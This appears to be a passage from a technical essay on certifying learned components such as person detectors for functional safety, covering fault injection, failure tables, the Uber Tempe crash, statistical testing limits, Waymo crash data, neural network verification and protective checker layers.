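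The usual accuracy score can also hide the damage. In one experiment on Faster R-CNN, bit flips in intermediate values changed the average score by less than 0.1%, although 0.7% of the pictures lost more than 30% of their correct boxes. Qutub and colleagues argue for counting damaged pictures instead.

Engineers have a good way to detect flipped bits in the weights. The weights are frozen, so the computer can regularly calculate a checksum over all of them and stop the arm if it differs from the stored value. This is a reference diagnostic like the curtain's emitter check. Intermediate values differ for every picture, so they have no reference, but a temporary flip there spoils only one picture. A permanently stuck bit is worse because it can affect many pictures in a row. Qutub and colleagues simulated 1,000 stuck bits in the weights and 1,000 in the intermediate values during a sequence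 of 126 video frames. After allowing for the harmless bits, they estimated that 3% of stuck bits in the weights and 1.8% of those in the intermediate values would create false objects that persisted from frame to frame. Persistently missed objects were much rarer.

Error-correcting memory also helps. The usual type repairs a single flipped bit, and detects two but cannot repair them. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues therefore studied double flips in the network of OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system, in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026). They ran 400 simulated one-minute drives for each method of choosing which bits to flip.

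| Bits flipped | Drives with an unsafe following distance | Drives with a lane departure | Drives with a forward collision | Drives with a side collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Two at random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Two chosen by a search for harmful bits | 42% | 76% | 25% | 61% |

The flips were timed for dangerous moments, such as when the car was closing in on the one ahead. Random flips were nearly harmless even then, but the comparison is somewhat uneven because Zhao and colleagues let the random method flip only sign bits, while the search could also flip exponent bits, which did most of the damage in the earlier experiments. Truly random flips might therefore do more harm than the table suggests. There are over 53 billion possible pairs of bits, so random testing alone would almost never find the worst ones.

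If the memory detects a double bit flip, the arm in a robot cell can simply stop, but a car at 35 miles per hour has no equally simple safe state.

For hardware faults, an assessor of a learned component may be better off than usual, because analysts can use fault injection to measure the share of dangerous failures instead of assuming that it is half. If the memory holding the weights had 1,000 uncorrected single-bit flips per billion hours, about 42 of them would change the detector's answers, based on the worst figure from Qutub and colleagues, compared with 500 under the usual assumption. The measured share applies to only one network, so engineers would have to repeat the measurement after retraining.

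### A failure table for a network

The National Academies list failure mode and effects analysis among the basic tools for safety-critical systems. Engineers use it to tabulate how each part of a circuit can fail and what effects each failure would have. A neural network has no such parts, because no single weight has its own function. An analyst can instead start from the ways the network's output can be wrong.

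Zhao and colleagues chose their faults in roughly this way. They listed five wrong outputs: unwanted acceleration, steering left, steering right, and acceleration combined with either kind of steering. They then used hazard analysis to work out when each would be dangerous. Acceleration, for example, is dangerous when the car is about 2.5 seconds or less behind a slower vehicle. A similar table for the robot cell might look like this.

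| Failure mode of the detector | Effect on the arm |
|---|---|
| Misses a person | Keeps moving |
| Reports a person who isn't there | Stops needlessly |
| Puts the box in the wrong place | Keeps moving if the software stops only for people near the arm |
| Finds and loses the same person from one image to the next | Depends on how the software combines images |

The table is useful because it covers nearly every way a list of boxes can be wrong and shows the designer what each mistake would do. The designer might decide, for instance, that the arm should stop for a person anywhere on the floor, so that a misplaced box does no harm.

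The curtain's table was useful because an entry such as "receiver stuck on" described one physical event, with a cause, a rate and a test that could find it. "Misses a person" is less useful because it covers failures caused by darkness, rain, a shift of six pixels, grey overalls or a flipped bit. These occur at different rates, and a measure against one may not help with the others. The National Academies name several general causes, such as gaps in the training data, a tendency to favour common cases over rare ones, misleading correlations and mistakes in labelling the pictures. These explain why a network has weak spots but don't show where they are.

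A computer can search for the conditions that cause failures. Dietterich describes work from 2024 by Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues on a system that detects runways. When they picked conditions at random, only 0.6% of the samples led to a failure. A search that focused on likely conditions, uncertain ones and the edges of known failures raised this to 57.2%. The failures evidently lay together in regions that the search could map, and such a map is much closer to a list of failure modes than a miss rate alone. However, a search can vary only the conditions its designers included. If a simulation of the robot cell had no setting for the colour of the floor, the search would never test a worker dressed in grey on a grey floor.

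The search also gave an estimated failure rate of about 0.58% for the runway detector. Like any such rate, it would change at an airport with different weather.

### The Tempe crash

In the last row of the robot cell's table, the detector finds and loses the same person. Something similar happened before the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the car's software registered as a woman pushed her bicycle across the road. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour.

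| Seconds before impact | The software classified her as | Path it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
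| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. More seriously, whenever the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, which showed her moving steadily towards the car's path, and predicted her path afresh. It treated an unknown object as stationary and normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane.

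Uber's software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to steer round the pedestrian. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because it was worried about false alarms. After that second, the software calculated that it couldn't avoid the collision within its braking limits, and it was not designed to brake hard just to soften an impact. It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

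A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that the car was about 50 metres from the woman 2.6 seconds before impact and could have stopped in about 42 metres within Uber's braking limits. A correct prediction of her path at that point would probably have saved her, even if the software had still classified her as a bicycle.

The car reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The NTSB named Uber's inadequate risk assessment and its poor oversight of operators among the contributing causes, and traced both to an inadequate safety culture. Investigators also found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", as quoted in WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*.

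A failure table with the entry "classifies a pedestrian as a vehicle" might not have alarmed anyone, since the car was supposed to avoid vehicles too. The danger arose because the software kept changing its classification and discarded the object's earlier positions each time. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes. A reviewer who had read the old rule could have asked what would happen if the classification kept changing. But somebody would have had to test the software with a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night to learn that it would keep changing in that case.

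## Statistical evidence in place of deterministic argument

Engineers can count how often the person detector misses someone, even though nobody can list every condition in which it will. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, propose basing the assessment on such counts. They argue that a safety system has to be predictable, but that a learned component may be predictable only statistically. An assessor would treat its errors as random dangerous failures, like those of a transistor, and count both toward the same limit on dangerous failures.

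In the robot cell, the plant's limit for the whole guard is 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. If the camera, the computer and the relays account for 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ of this, the network can make at most 10⁻⁷ dangerous errors per hour. Workers enter twice an hour, so the network can miss at most one entry in 20 million.

This breaks with IEC 61508, which treats software failures as systematic and assigns them no failure rate. But the assessor still has to look inside the network. Braband and Schäbe want the developer to disclose the model, and they explain why with one of the simplest learned models, a straight line fitted to points. In 1973, the statistician Anscombe constructed four sets of points with practically identical statistics. In the first set, the points scatter around the line as they should. In the second they follow a curve, in the third an outlier tilts the line, and in the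 fourth a single distant point determines its slope. The line gets an equally good score for fit on all four sets, so a good score does not show that the line is the right model.

### Two error formulas

Braband and Schäbe work through a system that sorts objects into two classes, "left" and "right", by a single measured number. With invented figures, it could guard the robot cell by measuring the width of whatever comes through the opening. People are the left class, with an average width m_L of 50 cm and a standard deviation σ_L of 8 cm. Loaded pallets are the right class, with m_R = 100 cm and σ_R = 10 cm. Both widths follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The system stops the arm for anything up to a threshold width z and lets anything wider pass. It can make two errors:

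α = 1 − Φ((z − m_L)/σ_L)

β = Φ((z − m_R)/σ_R)

Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point x standard deviations above its mean. α is the probability of the dangerous error, taking a person for a pallet. β is the probability of taking a pallet for a person, which only stops the arm needlessly. With a threshold of 66 cm, α is 2.3% and β is about 1 in 3,000. Lowering the threshold would reduce β but increase α, and raising it would do the opposite.

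Nobody knows the true averages and spreads, so the system has to estimate them from samples. A different sample of 100 people would give slightly different values. Braband and Schäbe therefore replace each estimate with a confidence limit, chosen to make the calculated error larger. For α, this means the highest plausible average and the highest plausible spread. (Their text says this, but their printed formula for the average gives the lower limit.) Each of the two limits has a small probability γ of being wrong, so they count α + 2γ against the budget.

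Their numbers are for a SIL 1 function that acts less than once a year and may fail on one demand in 10. They allot half of this to the hardware and half to the algorithm, so the algorithm's share is 0.05 = α + 2γ, for example with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125. With 100 people measured, the limits for the invented system are an average of 51.8 cm and a spread of 9.5 cm. At the 66 cm threshold, α is now 6.8% instead of 2.3%, which is above the 2.5% allowed. A threshold of 70.5 cm would bring α below 2.5%, but the arm would then stop for about 1 pallet in 630.

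Braband and Schäbe leave the reader to work out the case of SIL 4, where the limit is one failure in 10,000 demands. With the same split and the same 100 people, the threshold would have to be about 99 cm, and nearly half of all pallets would stop the arm. Measuring 10,000 people would lower the threshold to about 84 cm, and one pallet in 19 would stop the arm.

Even that result relies on the bell curve holding four standard deviations from the average, where the sample contains almost nobody. A worker carrying a plank sideways is wider than 84 cm, and a bell curve fitted to people with empty hands does not account for him. Braband and Schäbe call the example academic because it assumes that the true model is known. No comparable formula exists for a network with millions of weights. They end by challenging other researchers to take points in a plane that belong to two classes, choose any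 learning method, and give a safety argument whose assumptions somebody could check in practice. If nobody can do this, they write, at least some kinds of learning algorithm are unusable for safety.

### How long a clean record must be

Engineers can also skip the model, run the system and wait for failures. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in time t is e^(−λt). For 95% confidence, the test must be long enough that a system with rate λ would get through it without a failure only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λt) = 0.05 gives

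t = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ

For the detector's rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, this is 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years for one camera. The same formula gives the following times for the highest rate that each SIL permits.

| SIL | Highest rate per hour | Failure-free hours | With one unit | With 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
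| 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 years | 34 years |

Braband and Schäbe quote the same 300 million hours for SIL 4, but 3 million for SIL 1, which is ten times what the formula gives. Their SIL 1 figure is either a mistake or comes from a stricter rule that they don't explain.

The test is also hard to pass. A detector that makes exactly 10⁻⁷ dangerous errors per hour would fail it 19 times out of 20. To have a 90% chance of passing, a detector would need an error rate about 28 times lower than the one claimed. If one failure occurs and the engineers don't change the detector, they can still reach 95% confidence with about 47 million hours in total.

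### Images, entries and workers

A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 an hour. If every picture were an independent trial, a rate of 10⁻⁷ dangerous errors per hour would mean about 10⁻¹² per picture. To demonstrate that rate, the maker would have to test 3.2 trillion pictures without a dangerous error, which is the same 30 million hours of video.

If the detector misses a worker in one picture, it will probably miss him in the next, because the two pictures are nearly the same. Between pictures, a worker walking at 1.6 metres per second moves about 5 cm, and a crouching worker may not move at all. Treating the errors as independent can therefore make the detector look far more reliable than it is. Suppose it misses 7% of people in single pictures, and the arm is safe if the detector finds the person in at least one of 15 pictures taken over half a second. With independent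 errors, it would miss the person in all 15 about 5 times in a billion billion. But the worker in grey overalls scores 0.2 in every picture, so if the detector misses him in one, it misses him in all 15.

Entries are a better unit than pictures. Thirty million hours contain only 60 million entries, so most of the 3.2 trillion pictures add very little information. But entries aren't independent either, because the same people come in every day in the same clothes. By the standard statistical correction for such clusters, if one worker enters 1,000 times and the results for his entries have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, those entries carry about as much information as 10 independent ones.

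### The limits of testing

Butler and Finelli (1993), two NASA researchers, did similar arithmetic for aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. At their target of one failure in a billion 10-hour flights, waiting for a single failure would take 1.14 million years with one system on test and 114 years with 10,000. To meet that target, a flight control program that reads its inputs ten times a second can fail on no more than 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ of them, if each input is equally likely to cause a failure.

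They also tested whether fixing bugs during testing reduces the testing time needed. Reliability growth models plot how the failure rate falls as developers remove faults, then extend the curve to predict later rates. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, that time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

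Testing finds the frequent faults first, so further testing improves reliability less and less. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini analyse a command and control system whose average time between failures rose less than fourfold while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. They also cite a study of large programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. They argue that better statistical methods can't help because there is too little evidence.

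Neither paper rules out using testing to demonstrate modest reliability targets. Demonstrating Sizewell B's limit of one failure in 1,000 demands with 95% confidence takes only about 3,000 failure-free demands, whereas the cell's detector needs 60 million. IEC 61508 still recommends statistical testing, most strongly at SIL 4. But Daniels and Tudor point out that, according to part 7 of the standard, very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

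Butler and Finelli found one exception, a system that acts rarely but runs quickly in a test. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. The detector comes close to this case. A computer that replayed each recorded entry in one second would finish 60 million in less than two years, and 100 computers would need about a week. But first recording 60 million entries would take 1,000 cells 3.4 years, and someone must check whether the detector answered each one correctly. Butler and Finelli warn that this checking often takes longer than running the program.

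### Adding prior evidence

An assessor seldom starts from nothing. The developers may have built similar detectors before, or followed a method with a good record. Bayesian statistics can combine such evidence with a test by turning it into a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the assessor believed beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini derive the probability that a system runs for a further time t, after it has already run for t₀ without failing:

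P(no failure in t) = ((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))^a

The numbers a and b represent the assessor's prior belief. For an assessor with no prior knowledge, a is 1 and b is 0, and the formula becomes t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 hours without one is then one half. An assessor who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must therefore first observe a billion failure-free hours.

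If a is 1 and b is larger than 0, the system has an even chance of running for another b + t₀ hours without failure, so the prior has the same effect as b failure-free test hours that nobody had to run. An assessor who begins with a b of 1 million and tests for 1,000 hours without failure ends with 1,001,000 hours, so nearly all the confidence comes from the prior.

Such a strong belief needs justification, and Littlewood and Strigini find little. If a development method has succeeded in all n projects where it was used, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so eight successes out of eight give a 90% chance. Experience with similar products is hard to use because nobody has a measure of how similar two programs are. Combining several kinds of evidence raises confidence, but not dramatically.

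They later make a stronger argument, that assessors can gain high confidence in a program by becoming nearly sure it has no faults. This can work for the light curtain's short program but not for the detector, because nobody could plausibly be 99% sure that there is no picture of a person it would miss.

### The record of a driverless fleet

Driverless cars are the best test of the statistical approach so far, because they have driven long distances among the public and the law requires their operators to report crashes. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to drive to show that its death rate is no higher than the American average of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure formula, the fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day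 and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Showing that the cars are better takes longer. If their true death rate were 20% lower than human drivers', a fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating it. For a 5% improvement, it would need 215 billion. Injuries are more common than deaths, so 161 million miles would be enough to show a 20% improvement in the injury rate. The human death rate also changes over time. In 1994 it was 1.73 per 100 million miles.

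Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has since driven distances of this order. Two peer-reviewed studies by Kusano and colleagues compare its cars with human drivers in the same areas. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the first found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury over 7.1 million miles, and that the second, from 2025, extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports that the second study found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer with pedestrians. These differences are much larger than 20%, so the researchers needed far fewer miles to detect them.

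Waymo also publishes newer figures, which have not been peer-reviewed. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

| Crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row comes from about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. A gap that size is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the benefit varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, while rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%.

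Comparisons like this depend on many choices. Human drivers don't report every crash, so Waymo's benchmark assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, a national estimate that may be wrong for a particular city. In an independent analysis of about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) read the crash reports and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers. Insurance claims avoid some of these judgements and show a similar result. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles that found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than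 for drivers of the latest cars with modern driver assistance.

Together, these results are good evidence that the service as a whole caused less harm than human drivers would have in those cities and years. A functional safety target requires much stronger evidence. At 25 miles per hour, 271.3 million miles is about 11 million hours. Even with no serious crashes, that would demonstrate a rate no better than 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, nearly three times the rate allowed for the detector in the robot cell. The record is also weak evidence about deaths, because human drivers would have caused only about three over the same distance at the national rate, and Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries.

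A crash rate also differs from the failure rate of a learned component, because it includes crashes that other drivers caused and leaves out pedestrians whom the software failed to detect but the car didn't hit. A fleet can gather crash data only after somebody has decided to let it drive. Waymo calls the data a retrospective validation and uses a separate safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, to judge whether its system is ready. Kalra and Paddock suggest pilot projects, with rules that regulators revise as the evidence comes in.

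### A different plant

All these figures assume that future conditions will resemble those of the test, which is Schäbe's condition (B). Waymo's crash rate in the independent study was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% below in San Francisco and 4% above in Austin, although the Austin sample was small. An average over the study's four cities would be a poor guide to the crash rate in a fifth. Similarly, the detector's test results would be a poor guide to its performance in a plant with darker floors.

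If engineers know how simulated conditions differ from real use, they can correct for the difference. Dietterich describes a method called importance reweighting, in which engineers simulate dangerous situations more often than they occur in real use. They then weight the result of each simulated situation s by P(s)/Q(s), where P(s) is its probability in real use and Q(s) its probability in the simulation.

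Suppose crouching workers in grey make up 1 in 5,000 real entries but half of 10,000 simulated ones, and the detector misses 2,000 of them. Each miss has a weight of 1/2,500 because the simulation makes these workers 2,500 times as common as they really are. Together, the misses count as 0.8 in 10,000 entries, or 1 in 12,500. Without oversampling, 10,000 entries would contain about two such workers, far too few to estimate the miss rate reliably.

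But the result is accurate only if P is, and P would become wrong if the plant issued grey overalls to everyone. Any situation that nobody thought of is left out of the sum, which in effect sets its P to zero. A light curtain's failure rate also depends on its surroundings, but mainly through a few known influences, such as heat and voltage, that engineers can measure. Nobody knows all the influences on the detector's failure rate.

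### A new version

A failure-free record applies only to the version that produced it, so retraining the detector strictly resets the count of failure-free hours to zero. Suppose the detector misses someone after 20 million hours, and its maker adds pictures of that situation and retrains it. The plant would be foolish to refuse the improvement, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program, and that the only way to be confident in a fix seems to be to run the new version for a long time.

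Between six-monthly retrainings, 1,000 cameras collect 4.4 million hours of operation. Even if none of them fails, those hours support a claim of only about 7 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, seven times the detector's budget. Reaching 10⁻⁷ would take about 6,800 cameras, and the evidence for each version would be complete only when the next version replaced it. Waymo's published totals have a similar weakness, because they don't separate the miles by software version.

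An assessor could carry over part of the old version's record as a prior for the new one. But retraining can change every weight, so nobody has a way to justify counting one hour in ten rather than one in two or none at all. At one in ten, 30 million hours on the old version would count as 3 million for the new one.

Replaying recorded entries is more promising. A worker's behaviour before the arm stops hardly depends on the detector, so engineers can run the old recordings through each new version and have a count of the misses within days. The developers must never have used these recordings for training or for choosing between versions, or the detector will look better than it is. The recordings also become less representative as the plant gets new lamps and uniforms.

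A testing service of this kind may soon be available. In October 2026, the German certification company TÜV SÜD and QuantPi, which makes software for testing AI systems, announced plans to work together on statistical test evidence for AI in machines and robots. QuantPi's method tests a system as a black box, without access to its internal parameters or training data, and reports its behaviour with confidence limits that manufacturers could use towards certification. The announcement is a statement of intent and contains no validation results, error rates or sample sizes. A black-box test of the detector in the robot cell would still need about 60 million independent entries without a miss.

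## Proofs and protective layers around a learned component

Engineers who can't collect 60 million test entries for a learned component can instead try to prove that the network behaves correctly over a whole range of inputs, or surround it with simple devices that keep its mistakes from hurting anyone.

### How a proof works

Suppose the plant installs a second, much smaller network that sets the speed of the arm. Its only input is the distance d, in metres, from the arm to the nearest object, which a laser scanner measures. The plant requires that the speed never exceed 0.25 metres per second when d is 1 metre or less. The invented network has two units and an output:

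h₁ = max(0, d − 0.5)

h₂ = max(0, d − 0.8)

speed = 0.6h₁ − 0.5h₂

Testing a thousand distances would establish nothing for certain about the distances in between. A verifier, a program that searches for proofs, works with ranges instead. When d is between 0 and 1, h₁ is between 0 and 0.5 and h₂ is between 0 and 0.2. The highest speed these ranges allow is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, which is over the limit. But this estimate is too pessimistic because it combines the highest h₁ with the lowest h₂, and no single distance produces both.

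The verifier therefore splits the range at 0.8, where the second unit switches on. Below 0.8, h₂ is zero and the speed is at most 0.18. From 0.8 to 1, the formula simplifies to 0.1d + 0.1, so the speed is at most 0.20. The requirement holds at every distance up to 1 metre.

*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives the general form. A specification consists of a condition on the input (here, d is between 0 and 1) and a condition on the output (the speed is at most 0.25). The verifier has to determine whether every input that meets the first condition leads to an output that meets the second. If not, it returns a counterexample.

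Each unit that could be on or off can double the number of cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that this verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network. Practical verifiers try to rule out most cases without examining them one by one.

### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

Katz and colleagues tried their method on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It recommends a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict. Its developers stored the recommendations in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about fitting it in the memory of certified aircraft computers. They trained 45 small networks as a possible replacement, which together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 units and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft,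 two angles and two speeds.

Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations can rule out a mistake between the tested points. Katz and colleagues instead used a verifier to check ten properties. Two were that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead under certain conditions, and both held for all 42 networks checked. Another took about 110 hours to prove for 41 networks, and the verifier ran out of time on the remaining four. A further property failed on 35 networks, although this behaviour turned out to be acceptable. On one network, the verifier found an input for which the recommendation contradicted the original table, and the developers planned to correct this by retraining.

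Verifiers have since become much faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three programs settled all 186 combinations of an ACAS Xu network and a property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. If the developers retrained the networks, they could repeat every check within about six hours, whereas the person detector's failure-free record restarts with each new version.

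The proofs cover only the recommendations. Katz and colleagues did not show that an aircraft following those recommendations would avoid a collision, and left that to future work.

### Larger networks and narrower properties

The competition also included much larger networks. The table shows how many cases the best program settled, by proof or counterexample.

| Networks | Number of weights | Property | Cases settled |
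|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Correct recommendation over a range of distances, angles and speeds | 186 of 186 |
| Object recognition for indoor robots | 466,000 to 7.4 million | Same answer after a tiny camera movement, such as 0.01 mm | 99 of 100 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same answer after a slight change to the pixels | 160 of 200 |
| Photographs in 200 classes | 3.6 million | Same answer after a slight change to the pixels | 178 of 200 |

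The last two rows understate what the programs can do, because the organisers of the two photograph tests had removed the easiest cases. But proofs about the larger networks cover much narrower properties. An ACAS Xu proof can cover every position of another aircraft within a wide region, while a proof about the indoor robot's camera covers a movement smaller than the width of a hair.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this can make them less accurate. One network in the competition sorts small pictures into ten classes and gets 83.5% of them right. For 66.0% of the pictures, a verifier could prove that the answer stays right if every pixel changes by up to 2 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. A network of the same design trained to tolerate 8 steps was right on only 57.2% of pictures, and the verifier could prove this for only 35.5%.

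An assessor also has to trust the verifier, which is a program too. Eight of the 13 verifiers in the competition gave a wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample at least once, and the winner was among them, with one such failure. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds its numbers. Ladner and colleagues list requiring verifiers to output their proofs as a long-term goal, so that a separate program could check them.

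### Why "detects every pedestrian" has no proof

To prove that a detector finds every pedestrian, engineers would need a formula over pixels that picks out every image containing a pedestrian. Nobody can write that formula, which is the specification problem again. But for ACAS Xu, engineers can express "directly ahead" as a range of angles.

*Hermes Seal* (2026) replaces the condition with a finite set of labelled pictures. The detector must find every object labelled as safety-critical in those pictures, such as pedestrians and red lights. A computer can check this exactly, but the result is only a test score for those pictures.

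Another substitute is a proof that starts from one picture and covers every picture close to it. In the competition, a simplified version of the detector YOLOv2 had to keep at least one correct box around an object after any small change to the pixels. For the robot cell, such a proof could start from a picture in which the detector finds a standing worker, and cover every picture that differs by at most 2 brightness levels per pixel. If the worker took a step to the left, the pixels along his outline would change by far more than that, so the proof would not apply. The detector misses the crouching worker in grey overalls even in the unaltered picture, so a proof starting from that picture could show only that the detector also misses him in every picture close to it.

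Engineers can also describe pictures with a few meaningful numbers. One test in the competition used a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. Researchers had joined it to a second network that draws the camera's view from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. The combined network has only these four inputs, so a property can refer to metres and degrees, and nine programs settled all 60 cases. However, the proof covers only views the second network can draw. A similar network for the robot cell would have to draw grey overalls on a grey floor.

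Dietterich suggests proving that a network behaves smoothly between neighbouring training examples, meaning that its output stays within a set distance of a straight line between the two known outputs. Assessors now have to assume this smoothness, and a proof would test the assumption directly. But averaging two photographs pixel by pixel gives a double exposure, which no camera in the cell would produce. He therefore proposes working with descriptions of situations instead of pixels, and warns that existing methods may not scale.

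Proofs are therefore most useful for networks with a few measured inputs, such as the speed controller. For the person detector, engineers have to rely on protective layers outside the network.

### Checkers, backups and limits

Morikawa and Matsubara describe a separate safety mechanism that monitors a learned component's output or its effect on the machine. If the mechanism detects danger, it stops the component or substitutes a safe value. In this design, the mechanism must meet the SIL that the learned component would otherwise have needed, and engineers can treat the component as unrelated to safety. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in functional safety, grades uses of AI partly by whether this kind of separation exists.

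In the robot cell, a laser scanner could act as a checker. If any object comes within 0.8 metres of the arm's reach, a short program cuts the power, whatever the camera's detector reports. An assessor can read the whole program, which doesn't need to recognise people. The camera could still slow the arm when someone approaches, so that the scanner rarely has to stop it. But the scanner also stops the arm for pallets that come too close, and the plant wanted a camera partly to avoid such stops.

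A second kind of layer, which engineers call a Simplex architecture, switches to a backup. Suppose a network plans the arm's movements, and an older, thoroughly checked program can only bring the arm to rest without dropping its box. A monitor switches control to the older program when the network's plan becomes dangerous. It has to do this while the backup can still stop the arm in time. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second and the arm takes half a second to stop, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second can cover 0.96 metres before the arm stops, so the monitor must switch before anyone is closer than that.

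The plant can also limit speed and force in the motor electronics, so no command can exceed them. A 20-kilogram load moving at 2 metres per second carries 40 joules of energy, but at 0.25 metres per second it carries about 0.6 joules. The limit protects even a worker whom no sensor has detected, although the arm then takes eight times as long to move a box.

### What a checker is worth

Suppose a network gives one dangerous command every 1,000 hours, and a checker fails to stop 1 in 1,000 of them. If the two fail independently, the rate of dangerous commands that get through is

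10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ per hour.

Demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour directly takes about 3 million failure-free hours, whereas demonstrating the two parts separately takes about 3,000 hours for the network and 3,000 trials for the checker.

Now suppose that 5% of the dangerous commands have a cause that also blinds the checker, such as a cloud of dust that covers both the camera and the scanner. The rate becomes

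10⁻³ × (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

That is about 50 times worse and does not meet even SIL 1. A better checker would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining danger comes from the shared causes. Even if it caught every dangerous command that did not come from a shared cause, the rate would still be 5 × 10⁻⁵.

The plant in the example tolerates 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. Even if the checker alone missed only 1 in 10,000 dangerous commands, shared causes could be allowed to let through no more than about 1 in 7,700. To demonstrate this by observation, engineers would have to see about 23,000 dangerous commands without a shared failure. If a dangerous command occurs every 1,000 hours, that takes 23 million hours, so most of the original testing burden remains.

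Engineers therefore need a physical reason why the two should not fail together. A light curtain works as a checker for the camera because the colour of a worker's overalls doesn't affect whether he blocks a beam. Dust, smoke and a shared power supply could still affect both. Morikawa and Matsubara require engineers to analyse such common causes, and the ways a failure of one device could spread to the other, and then change the design to remove them.

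### Shared errors between versions

Another approach is to build several versions of the same function and hope they make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified missile-defence system from the same specification. When each version was run on a million test cases, most were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as would be expected if the versions failed independently. Some programmers had made the same mistake, and others had made different mistakes in handling the same difficult inputs.

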